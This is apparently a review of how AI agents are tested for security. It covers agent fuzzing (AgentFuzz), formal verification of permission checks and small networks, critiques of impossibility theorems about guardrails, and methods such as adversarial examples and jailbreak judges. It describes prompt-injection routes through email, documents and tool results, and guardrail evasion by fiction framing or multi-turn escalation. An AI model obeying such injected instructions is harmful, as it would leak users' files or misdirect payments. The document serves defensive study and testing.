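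AgentFuzz selects the request with the highest score and changes it. If the agent used the wrong tool, a language model rewords the request. If the agent used the right tool but a condition in the code blocked the path, AgentFuzz calculates a value that satisfies the condition and inserts it into the request. In the `ElasticsearchPermissionCheck` case, the search text had to contain a particular label. Once a request reaches the dangerous function, AgentFuzz adds harmless test code to the request and checks whether that code also reaches the function.

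The researchers tested 20 open-source agents that offered a web service and had more than 1,000 stars on GitHub. AgentFuzz found 828 calls to dangerous functions and reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents. The researchers then exploited all 34 by hand. The vulnerabilities received at least 23 CVE numbers. The tests took 69 hours of processor time in total, and the language model cost at most $6.90 per agent.

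LLMSmith, the earlier static tool that traces calls but not data flow, found 10 of these vulnerabilities in the same agents and raised 332 false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair to static analysis, because 16 of the 25 vulnerabilities that LLMSmith missed involved functions that its developers could easily have added to its list of dangerous ones. It missed the other nine because of Python's indirect calls, and a longer list would not have helped.

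To estimate how many vulnerabilities AgentFuzz had missed, the researchers examined 83 randomly chosen calls that it had not reported and found one that was vulnerable. At that rate, the remaining calls would include about nine more, though a single case is a poor basis for an estimate. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) extends the approach to vulnerabilities that involve several tools.

### Two comparisons of methods on the same code

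Two 2026 studies compared several methods on the same short programs, many of them written by language models. Neither study examined an AI system, so they are useful here only for showing how the methods differ.

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, collected 8,918 C++ programs that solve 851 programming-competition tasks. Three openly available language models wrote 7,223 of them and people wrote 1,695. The researchers applied two static analysers and ran the programs with sanitisers on the tasks' public tests. They also used ESBMC, a formal tool that searches mathematically for an input that causes an error, but they limited it to ten iterations of each loop. The table gives the share of programs in which each method reported a problem.

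| Method | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| cppcheck (static) | 34–46%, depending on the model | 45% |
| clang-tidy (static) | 28–34%, depending on the model | 59% |
| Sanitisers (dynamic) | 9.3% of programs that compiled | 2.6% of programs that compiled |
| ESBMC (formal) | 56.9% of programs with a verdict | 60.1% of programs with a verdict |

The sanitisers made the AI-written code look worse, but ESBMC made it look slightly better. After adjustment for how many tests each program passed, the odds of a sanitiser report were 2.15 times as high for AI-written code (95% confidence interval 1.52–3.03). The odds of ESBMC reporting an error were 0.75 times as high (0.61–0.92).

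The methods also flagged mostly different programs. Among the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitisers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280. Both methods flagged only 120 programs, about 7% of the 1,817 flagged by at least one.

Two of the AI-written programs show how this happens. One computes *n* − 1, which overflows if *n* is the smallest integer that C++ can store. ESBMC, which also checks inputs that a task's rules exclude, found that input, but no public test contained it. The other counts the rounds of a loop, and the counter overflows after about two billion. The sanitisers caught this overflow on three of eight tests, while ESBMC stopped after ten rounds and reported success.

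ESBMC reached a verdict on only 39.9% of the programs. It hit its 60-second limit on 3,036 of them and could not parse another 2,315. At first it failed to parse 89.9% of the human-written programs, mostly because of one line that many competition programmers put at the top of their code. The ESBMC comparison of AI and human code is therefore weak. The sanitiser result is firmer, but it comes from three fairly small models and is little evidence about the leading ones.

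Pourleyli and colleagues asked how often Python code that passes static checks fails when someone attacks it. They scanned 1,355 samples from three security collections with Bandit and Semgrep, which found nothing in 654. A language model then proposed 394 possible weaknesses in 235 of those files. The same model, with different instructions, wrote attacks and ran them in isolated containers, confirming 120 weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files that had passed. The static scans took 77 seconds, while proposing and testing the weaknesses took 28.7 hours and 96.3 million tokens.

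The 12.7% figure is a poor guide to ordinary code because about 88% of the confirmed weaknesses came from one collection of deliberately risky programs. In the only hand-curated collection, the model confirmed just 2 of 37 candidates. The model was also testing candidates it had flagged itself, and no human expert reviewed its verdicts. For example, it confirmed all 15 candidates in one category of predictable random numbers, where an "attack" may only need to show that the program uses an ordinary random-number generator.

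### When an attack fails to trigger

In the Python comparison, the model failed to trigger 208 of the 394 suspected weaknesses, and it could not reliably test another 46. Some of these were probably false alarms, but we can't tell how many from the figures. An attack that needed a network connection or special privileges could not have worked in the test containers. Other attacks may have failed because the model wrote them badly.

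One working attack proves a weakness exists, but a failed attack rules out only the input and conditions the evaluator tried. Suppose a parser fails only when four particular bytes have one exact value. There are about 4.3 billion possible values, so a million random attempts would have roughly a 0.02% chance of triggering the failure. Coverage guidance helps if the program checks the bytes one at a time, because each correct byte reaches a new branch, but it helps much less if the program compares all four at once.

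With agents, the conversation history also matters. In the vulnerability that AgentFuzz missed, the agent stored the attacker's text in one exchange and passed it to the dangerous function in the next. The model may also refuse a crude attack but accept a better one. For 14 of the 34 vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz found, Liu, Zhang and colleagues had to add prompt-injection techniques before a harmful version of the request would work. If static analysis finds a path from the office assistant's mailbox to `run_script` and ten hostile emails fail to exploit it, the developers should still close the path, because an attacker can keep trying new versions.

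## What can formal verification prove about an AI system?

A proof could cover every email that an attacker might send to the office assistant, not only the ten that an evaluator tried. But a proof is possible only if someone can state the property to be proved exactly and the part being verified is small enough to analyse. In practice, this limits proofs to pieces of the surrounding code and fairly small neural networks.

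### Proofs about the surrounding code

The office assistant's permission check might look like this, much simplified:

```python
def allowed(request, approved):
    if request.kind != "send":
        return True
    if request.domain == "company.com":
        return True
    return request.id in approved
```

The company wants to know that this check allows a message to an outside address only if the user has approved that message. A verification tool translates the code and the opposite of this rule into a logical formula, then passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a counterexample, which is an outside message that the check allows without approval.

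Here the solver finds a contradiction. In a counterexample, the request is a "send", so the code gets past the first `return`. The domain is not `company.com`, so the code gets past the second. The last line returns true only if the message's number is on the list of approvals, and in a counterexample it isn't. The solver has therefore proved that the rule holds for every possible request without trying any of them.

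An attacker still has several ways around the check. A separate function extracts the domain from the address, and if it treats "anna@company.com, spy@elsewhere.net" as a single internal address, the message goes out. If the assistant edits a message after the user approves it, the number on the list no longer refers to the text the user saw. The check also allows everything that isn't a "send", so a report script that uploads a file gets through. The proof remains correct in all these cases because each one breaks an assumption or falls outside the rule.

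Researchers have verified much larger pieces of code. seL4 is a small kernel, the part of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program can use. In 2009, its developers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C behave as a mathematical specification requires, and a computer checked every step. Therefore, no input can make that code write past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that a program running on seL4 can't alter another program's memory unless the system's settings give it access.

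The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. If the office assistant ran its report scripts in a separate compartment on such a kernel, a hijacked script could not read the mailbox program's memory. But isolation does not stop a model from misusing access the company deliberately gave it.

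Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should work on. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance. Their description of it is modest: mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions, such as copying data out of a system without permission. (One co-author's company makes tools for overseeing agents and could benefit from this recommendation, as the paper discloses.)

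### Local robustness, worked through on a small network

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and applies a function to the total. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

One property that researchers can state exactly for such a network is local robustness: every input within distance ε of *x* receives the same classification as *x*. If distance means the largest change to any single number in the input, the definition is

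class(*x*′) = class(*x*) for every *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for all *i*

Suppose a tiny network describes an email by two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and flags it as suspicious if the output *y* is positive:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)
- *y* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂

For an email with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.5, both *h*₁ and *h*₂ are 0.5, so *y* = 0.5 and the network flags the email. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can move *x*₁ anywhere in [0.9, 1.1] and *x*₂ anywhere in [0.4, 0.6]. We want to prove that *y* stays positive.

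The quickest method is to track the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The lowest value of *x*₁ − *x*₂ is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the highest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. The range of *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 is also 0.3 to 0.7. Neither is ever negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged, and *y* lies between 2 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1 and 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. Since this range includes negative numbers, the method cannot prove that *y* is always positive.

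The network is in fact robust here. The value −0.1 combines the smallest *h*₁, which needs *x*₁ = 0.9, with the largest *h*₂, which needs *x*₁ = 1.1, and *x*₁ can't be both. If we keep the formulas instead of the ranges, then since both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged,

*y* = 2(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) = *x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 1

This is smallest when *x*₁ = 0.9 and *x*₂ = 0.6, where it equals 0.1. So *y* is always at least 0.1, and no permitted change can get the email past the filter.

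The guarantee does not hold at ε = 0.15, where the attacker can choose *x*₁ = 0.85 and *x*₂ = 0.65, which gives *y* = −0.1. A proof at ε = 0.1 is therefore useful only if 0.1 is a realistic limit on how much an attacker can change each input.

### Branch-and-bound

Exact formulas become unmanageable in a large network, so most tools use cheap bounds and divide the problem whenever the bounds are too loose. This is branch-and-bound. In the example, we could split the range of *x*₁ into three pieces and calculate the bounds again for each:

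| *x*₁ | *h*₁ is at least | *h*₂ is at most | *y* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 to 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The lower bound is positive in every piece, and the pieces cover the whole range, so the proof is complete. The choice of split matters. If we had divided *x*₂ instead, the piece containing *x*₂ = 0.6 would have given a lower bound of −0.1 however thin we made it.

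A tool can also split the problem into cases, according to whether each ReLU passes its input on or returns 0. If ε is 0.3, then *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 both range from −0.1 to 1.1, so each ReLU could do either. That makes four cases, each with its own linear formula for *y*. In the case where *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is positive, *y* is negative, and the tool finds a counterexample at *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0.8, where *y* = −0.5.

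Before splitting, a tool can bound an undecided ReLU with straight lines. For an input *z* between −0.1 and 1.1, ReLU(*z*) is never more than 1.1 × (*z* + 0.1)/1.2. This bound is somewhat loose, since at *z* = 0 it is about 0.09 while the true value is 0, but it keeps track of how the output depends on the network's inputs, which the simple ranges do not.

A network with *n* undecided ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every case. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, because it would also solve many other hard problems quickly.

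The difficulty arises because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. With enough of these pieces, a network can calculate whether a choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. A tool that could always decide quickly whether the network's output can reach a certain value could therefore solve any such logic puzzle.

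NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Reluplex extends simplex, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, by letting values break the ReLU rule temporarily and then repairing them. It only occasionally splits a ReLU into its two cases. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so splitting them all could have meant checking about 10⁹⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex still proved several properties, for example that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

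### How far the tools have come

Researchers compare their neural-network verification tools each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the latest edition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters (the weights and other numbers set in training), but only 18 problems used it. Some of these allow a change to a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values, which makes verification much harder.

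α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the 2025 competition, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082.

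Language models are hard to verify because of their architecture as well as their size. They are transformers, whose attention calculations are more complicated than ReLUs. The competition includes two image-classifying transformers, which their designers cut down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The problems allow each colour value to change by 1/255, which a person would not notice. A language model that could run the office assistant would have billions of parameters, so the tools would need to improve enormously before they could verify even its local robustness.

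The verifiers are programs and can have bugs. A tool in VNN-COMP gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, they run the network on the counterexample to check it. A false proof would score as correct if no other tool refuted it. The organisers partly address this by including problems with known answers, among them 100 logic puzzles turned into networks. Checking the verifiers matters more now that AI writes some of them. The tool that came second in 2026, vibecheck, was mostly the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, over two months.

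Even a correct proof applies to exact arithmetic, and rounding on the deployed hardware can break it.

### Why nobody has specified resistance to prompt injection

Even if the tools could handle a full-size language model, the evaluator would still need a property to prove, and local robustness is a poor fit for text. A slightly altered photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign. But changing one letter turns "do not send the file" into "do now send the file", while a complete rewording may leave the meaning unchanged.

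The designers of one set of problems in the competition tried to get round this. They collected questions about whether a chatbot is human and requests for medical advice, and generated rewordings of each one. A language model turned each sentence and rewording into a list of 30 numbers. For each sentence, the designers drew the smallest box that contained all its rewordings. The tools had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

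This is a real proof about text, and such a classifier could screen messages before they reach a larger model. However, the proof covers only the classifier and not the language model that produces the numbers, so an attacker's rewording is not guaranteed to land inside the box.

The property to be proved is also hard to define. We could require that the assistant's output never depend on an outsider's email. That rule is precise, but it would prevent the assistant from summarising the email. We could require only that the assistant's actions never depend on the email. This would stop many attacks, but it would also stop the assistant from carrying out a user's request to "book whatever time Anna suggests". If we allow the email to supply facts but not instructions, we need an exact definition of an instruction. "Our bank details have changed" is grammatically a statement of fact, but it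 may cause the assistant to put a criminal's account number in a payment request.

We want the assistant to do what its user would want, but the user's wishes are not in the input, and the user may not have thought about the case. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) treats missing specifications as a general problem with machine learning. People use machine learning largely for tasks they don't know how to program, and if they could write down exactly what the system should do in every case, they might not need to train a model.

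An evaluator can still specify parts of the problem precisely. For example, a permission check can enforce the rule "No document leaves the company without approval" even if the model has obeyed an injected instruction. Some agent designs extend this idea so that developers can prove more about the agents. But these rules don't stop a hidden line in an email from slanting the model's summary.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

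Some researchers want to go much further and prove things about an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically the system's surroundings and how the system affects them. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

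Critics object that a proof applies to a mathematical description of the world, not to the world itself. Supporters have suggested applying formal verification to DNA synthesisers, the machines that build DNA to order. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people would require a model of the human body accurate enough to predict the sequence's effects over years, as well as detailed measurements of real bodies to put into the model, and nobody is close to having either. The critics raise a similar problem with misinformation, since whether a chatbot's answer misleads people depends on who reads it and where they post it. They also doubt that more capable AI will solve these problems in time, because the systems that could build such models might already be dangerous.

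Defenders of the proposal reply that their claim is narrower than the one being criticised. They could prove that a synthesiser can't produce certain known pathogens, or that nobody can operate it without the right credentials, without proving that a sequence is harmless in every way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also says that a world model need not be complete. If its builders are unsure about something, they can allow for more possibilities than will occur.

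This reply works well for the office assistant, because we can prove the rule about outside messages without predicting the language model. The proof about the permission check holds even if the model might request anything at any time. But we can't assume that the user might approve anything, because that would include approving a theft. To prove that no confidential document reaches a competitor, we would need to know how people respond to approval requests when they're busy, and nobody has a reliable model of that.

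Formal verification can provide narrow guarantees, as its defenders argue, but its critics are right that most of the worrying outcomes fall outside them. For example, a synthesiser that refuses every pathogen on a list may still produce a new pathogen. Similarly, a probability limit of one in a million is correct only if the world model behind it is correct, and an attacker will look for whatever that model left out.

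### Vassilev's theorem on guardrails

Other researchers have tried to prove that complete security is impossible. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails (rules, filters or classifiers that help decide which prompts a system accepts) can stop every hostile prompt. IEEE Security & Privacy published the article in 2026. That June, NIST, where Vassilev works, announced it as a mathematical proof that some prompt will always get past an AI system's rules.

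The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It goes as follows:

1. Let Γ be the set of all prompts that a policy blocks. Γ is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Let *C* be a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof.
3. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a prompt in Γ. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, the statement must be true for infinitely many *x*.
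4. Now write a program that goes through every *x* in Γ and every possible proof until *C* accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*. It then outputs that *x*.
5. Only one part of this program depends on *n*, and writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long.
6. If the program ever produced an *x*, a program of 10,020 bits would have output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is impossible, so *C* never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

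The six steps are a sound way to show that some true statements about the length of computer programs have no proof. But they don't support Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy. The prompts in the argument all belong to Γ, which Vassilev defines as the prompts that the policy blocks. A blocked prompt stays blocked even if the checker can't prove that it has no short program.

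A guardrail that refuses every prompt shows that the conclusion about evasion doesn't follow from the theorem. Its Γ contains every possible prompt, so Γ is infinite and all six steps apply. The theorem holds, so there are true statements about program length that the checker can't prove, but no prompt gets past the guardrail.

A guardrail that refuses everything is useless, but some useful guardrails can also block every harmful prompt. For example, a company could build an assistant that accepts only 20 fixed requests, such as "show sales for March", and rejects all other text. Someone could review all 20, and an attacker would have no others to try. A theorem that ruled out every practical guardrail would have to take usefulness into account, for example by showing that no guardrail can accept all harmless prompts and block all harmful ones. It would also need a definition of "harmful",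 which Vassilev leaves to each organisation's policy.

The article also gives a version of the theorem for real systems, which can take in only a limited amount of text. The proof of this version has a further problem, because in one of its two cases the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. The proof counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker rejects the false statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

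There doesn't yet seem to be a published reply to the proof. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) makes a similar leap about systems that combine a language model with a formal verifier. It argues that there will always be true statements the verifier can't prove, and that an attacker could use them to make the system fail or run forever. But a system can set a time limit and refuse whatever it hasn't verified by then. An unprovable statement would then result in a refused request, and the attacker would gain nothing except perhaps a way to waste the system's time.

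Although the proof is weak, attackers regularly get past the guardrails that companies use, for instance by presenting a request as fiction or building up to it over several messages. These attacks, rather than the proof, are the evidence that organisations should follow NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails as they find them, and limit the damage when one succeeds.

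### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem is a better basis for an impossibility argument because it concerns what programs do. It applies to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. Meyer used it to show that no analyser can be both sound and complete.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides whether to run them. The only rule is that a program must never "open the safe", meaning perform some forbidden action. Suppose a gatekeeper could always tell whether a program obeys this rule. For any computation *M*, we could write a program that carries out *M* and then opens the safe. This program obeys the rule only if *M* never finishes, so the gatekeeper could determine whether any computation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm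 can do this, so no algorithm can be such a gatekeeper.

One of the examples is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, but mathematicians have been trying to prove this since 1742 without success. The program will pass any test we have time to run, but nobody can currently certify that it will never open the safe.

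For a rule such as "never open the safe", violations are easier to establish than compliance. If a program opens the safe, running it for long enough will show this, but no method can confirm compliance for every program that obeys the rule. For some other rules, no method can confirm every violation either. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. Two reports that have matched so far may differ later, and if one is shorter, the program may still be working on the rest.

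A time limit makes every program checkable in principle, because the gatekeeper can run it until time is up. Pérez-Acle shows that no method that is always right can be much faster than this for all programs. A program could run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. If the gatekeeper finished early, the program would have time left to make the prediction wrong.

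A gatekeeper can still be safe if it runs only the programs it has proved safe and refuses the rest, including the Goldbach program. It will then refuse some harmless programs, and Pérez-Acle proves that this is unavoidable for any correct set of rules. This may matter little in practice, since in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases were rare and came mainly from programs designed to cause trouble. That is less reassuring if an attacker can influence which programs the assistant writes.

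Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concludes more broadly from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly general AI systems. The paper also discusses Melo and colleagues' opposing argument that a system guaranteed to finish on a limited range of inputs can in principle be checked exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for a single fixed system (although the check may take impossibly long) but argues that it doesn't help with a system that keeps modifying itself.

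For most security evaluations, the concession matters more than the theorem, because an evaluator usually has one version of one system, with limits on how much text it reads and how long it runs. The small email filter was such a system, and we could prove exactly what it did. We can't do the same for the office assistant's language model because it is too large and has no specification. Gumbau Mezquita's point about change still applies, since a proof about one set of weights doesn't carry over when the company installs a new model. The proof about the permission check still holds after such a change because it doesn't depend on which model makes the requests.

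## How is a model's behaviour tested for security?

Nobody can prove how the office assistant's language model will respond to hostile mail, so an evaluator has to test it by sending some. ETSI divides this testing into designing the tests, running them and evaluating the results.

In a typical test, an evaluator might choose a goal for an imaginary attacker, such as sending the salary file to an outside address. She hides an instruction to do this in a supplier's email, puts the email in a test mailbox and asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail. The software logs every tool request. If the log includes a request to send the salary file outside the company, the attack got past the model, even if the summary looks normal. The evaluator also notes whether the permission check then blocked the request, because a refusal by the model and a refusal by code are different kinds of protection.

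One email proves very little, so the evaluator needs a way to produce many more.

### Producing test inputs

Mutation testing alters an input that the system handles correctly. A fuzzer that changed bytes at random would turn most emails into gibberish, so testers use changes that suit the data. ETSI describes a fuzzer that adds a little noise to photographs. A tester could change an email's sender, translate its text or move a hidden instruction from the message into an attachment.

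Metamorphic testing, like differential testing, works even if the tester doesn't know the right output. It relies on a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for two related inputs must compare. ETSI's example is sin *x* = sin(*x* + 2π). A tester who doesn't know the value of sin 1 can still check that a program gives the same answer for 1 and 1 + 2π.

A useful relation for the office assistant is that adding an irrelevant paragraph to an email must not change which tools the assistant calls:

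tools(*u*, *m*) = tools(*u*, *m* + *p*)

Here *u* is the user's request, *m* is the email and *p* is the extra paragraph. Suppose the user asks for a reply to Anna's email about a meeting, and the assistant searches the document store and sends a message. The tester then extends the email with a paragraph about repairs to the lift in Anna's office. If the assistant now also runs a report script, the tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing the ideal reply.

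The relation compares the tools used, not the wording of the reply, because the wording varies from run to run anyway. The choice of tools can vary too, so the tester should run both versions several times before attributing a difference to the paragraph. The tester also has to decide what counts as irrelevant. For example, the lift is relevant if the meeting is on Anna's floor, the fifth. An assistant that leaks the salary file both with and without the paragraph still passes the test. For a more direct security test, *p* can be an attacker's instruction, which should not change the tools used either.

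The differential testing used earlier to compare a library's CPU and GPU versions also works on models. The tester gives two models the same email and looks into any case where they request different tools.

The methods above don't aim at a particular mistake. Adversarial testing does. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. One of the simplest ways to make one is the fast gradient sign method:

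*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∇*J*)

*J* is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. Its gradient, ∇*J*, shows whether *J* rises or falls as each number in the input increases. The method moves every number by ε in the direction that raises *J*.

The small email filter from the discussion of formal verification shows how this works. Near the email *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0.5, its output is *y* = *x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 1, and it flags the email if *y* is positive. To lower *y*, an attacker decreases *x*₁ and increases *x*₂. With ε = 0.15, the new input is (0.85, 0.65) and *y* = −0.1, so the email gets through. The attack finds the same counterexample as before in one step. With ε = 0.1 it fails, as the earlier proof guarantees.

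Calculating the gradient requires access to the model's weights. Without them, an attacker can estimate it by raising and lowering one number in the input at a time and watching the output. An attacker can also build the attack on a different model, because adversarial examples made for one model often work on others, even those with different architectures and training data. ETSI notes that this makes it worthwhile for testers to keep a database of examples.

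These methods suit images better than text, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.15. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that rewrite the text directly.

### Deciding when to stop

Testers of ordinary code can count the branches they have exercised. The nearest equivalent for a neural network is neuron coverage, where a neuron is one of the network's nodes. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input:

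coverage = (number of neurons *n* with φ(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some test input *x*) / (total number of neurons)

φ(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* when the network receives *x*. The formula that ETSI prints requires the neuron to exceed *t* for every test input, but then extra tests could only lower the coverage. ETSI's formulas for several related measures need just one such input, which makes more sense.

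Suppose a network has four neurons, the threshold is 0.5, and a tester tries two emails:

| Test email | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *n*₃ | *n*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting request | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Invoice | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

The meeting request covers *n*₁ and *n*₃, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. The invoice adds *n*₂ and raises it to 75%. To reach 100%, the tester has to find an email that activates *n*₄. (If we required every email to exceed the threshold, only *n*₁ would count and the invoice would have lowered coverage to 25%.)

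Surprise adequacy measures how different a test input is from the training data, as judged by the network's own neurons. The tester records the outputs of a group of neurons as a list of numbers, called an activation trace, and compares it with the traces of the training inputs. One version divides two distances:

surprise = *d*₁ / *d*₂

*d*₁ is the distance from the new input's trace to the nearest training trace of the same class. *d*₂ is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class. If a filter labels a new email harmless, and *d*₁ = 0.3 and *d*₂ = 0.6, the surprise is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. An email with *d*₁ = 0.9 and the same *d*₂ scores 1.5. It is a more interesting test because it is unlike the harmless emails in the training data.

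Neither measure predicts well whether an attacker will succeed. ETSI warns against relying on coverage alone, citing a 2019 study by Dong and colleagues that found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. The four-neuron network shows one reason. Two emails, one activating *n*₁ and *n*₂ and the other *n*₃ and *n*₄, give 100% coverage but try only 2 of the 16 combinations of active and inactive neurons. The attacker's email may produce one of the other 14, or it may activate the same neurons as an ordinary invoice.

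ETSI suggests stopping when a direct measure of robustness reaches a target set in advance. One such measure is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. In the small email filter, changing each input by at most ε near our example changes *y* by at most 4ε, because the multipliers are 1 and −3. Since *y* starts at 0.5, the filter is safe there for any ε below 0.125. This agrees with the earlier results, where 0.1 was safe and 0.15 was not. But the constant can be infeasible to calculate for a whole large network and, like local robustness, is poorly suited to text.

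For a language model, it is more useful to count the kinds of attack the testers have tried. NIST's catalogue lists four aims for an attacker, the office assistant has three tools, and hostile text can arrive by three routes: email, the document store or a tool's results. That makes 36 combinations of aim, tool and route, although a few may make no sense. A tester who sends 200 emails, all meant to make the assistant leak a file by message, has covered one combination.

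Attack success rates can differ greatly between input channels. VentureBeat reports on Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6. Attacks typed into the chat rarely worked, while those that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often.

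A list of combinations shows what testers tried but not how hard they tried. Testers could complete the whole list with one clumsy email per combination and learn almost nothing about the model's security.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

The most dependable way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to check what the assistant did. A short program can search the log for a message to an outside address with the salary file attached, and it will give the same answer every time. It can still miss an attack its author didn't anticipate, such as one where the assistant pastes the salaries into the body of the message.

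*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that used both programmatic checks and a language model to judge attacks. In most scenarios, a program first checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user. To count as successful, an attack needed a score above 7 on each criterion. The organisers chose this threshold based on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

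Some faults appear only in the overall pattern of behaviour. A statistical oracle can detect these by giving a probability instead of a definite pass or fail. Suppose the assistant has long sent outside messages in response to 2% of ordinary emails, and after a model update it does so for 50 out of 1,000. Each message might look reasonable, but if the underlying rate were still 2%, the chance of seeing 50 or more would be well below one in a million. This method would not detect a single theft among 1,000 normal messages.

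A second system can also serve as the reference, but it may share the first one's weaknesses. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition on other models, the 44 that had worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. If two models respond to an email in the same way, both may have followed the attacker's instructions.

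Programs can't check some outputs, such as a slanted summary or an answer containing dangerous advice. Researchers increasingly use another language model to judge these, because it is cheaper than using people. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. (A jailbreak is a prompt that users write to get a model to break its own rules.) A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 (the share of flagged answers that were harmful) and a recall of 0.974 (the share of harmful answers that were flagged). Three general-purpose language models had precisions of 0.81–0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

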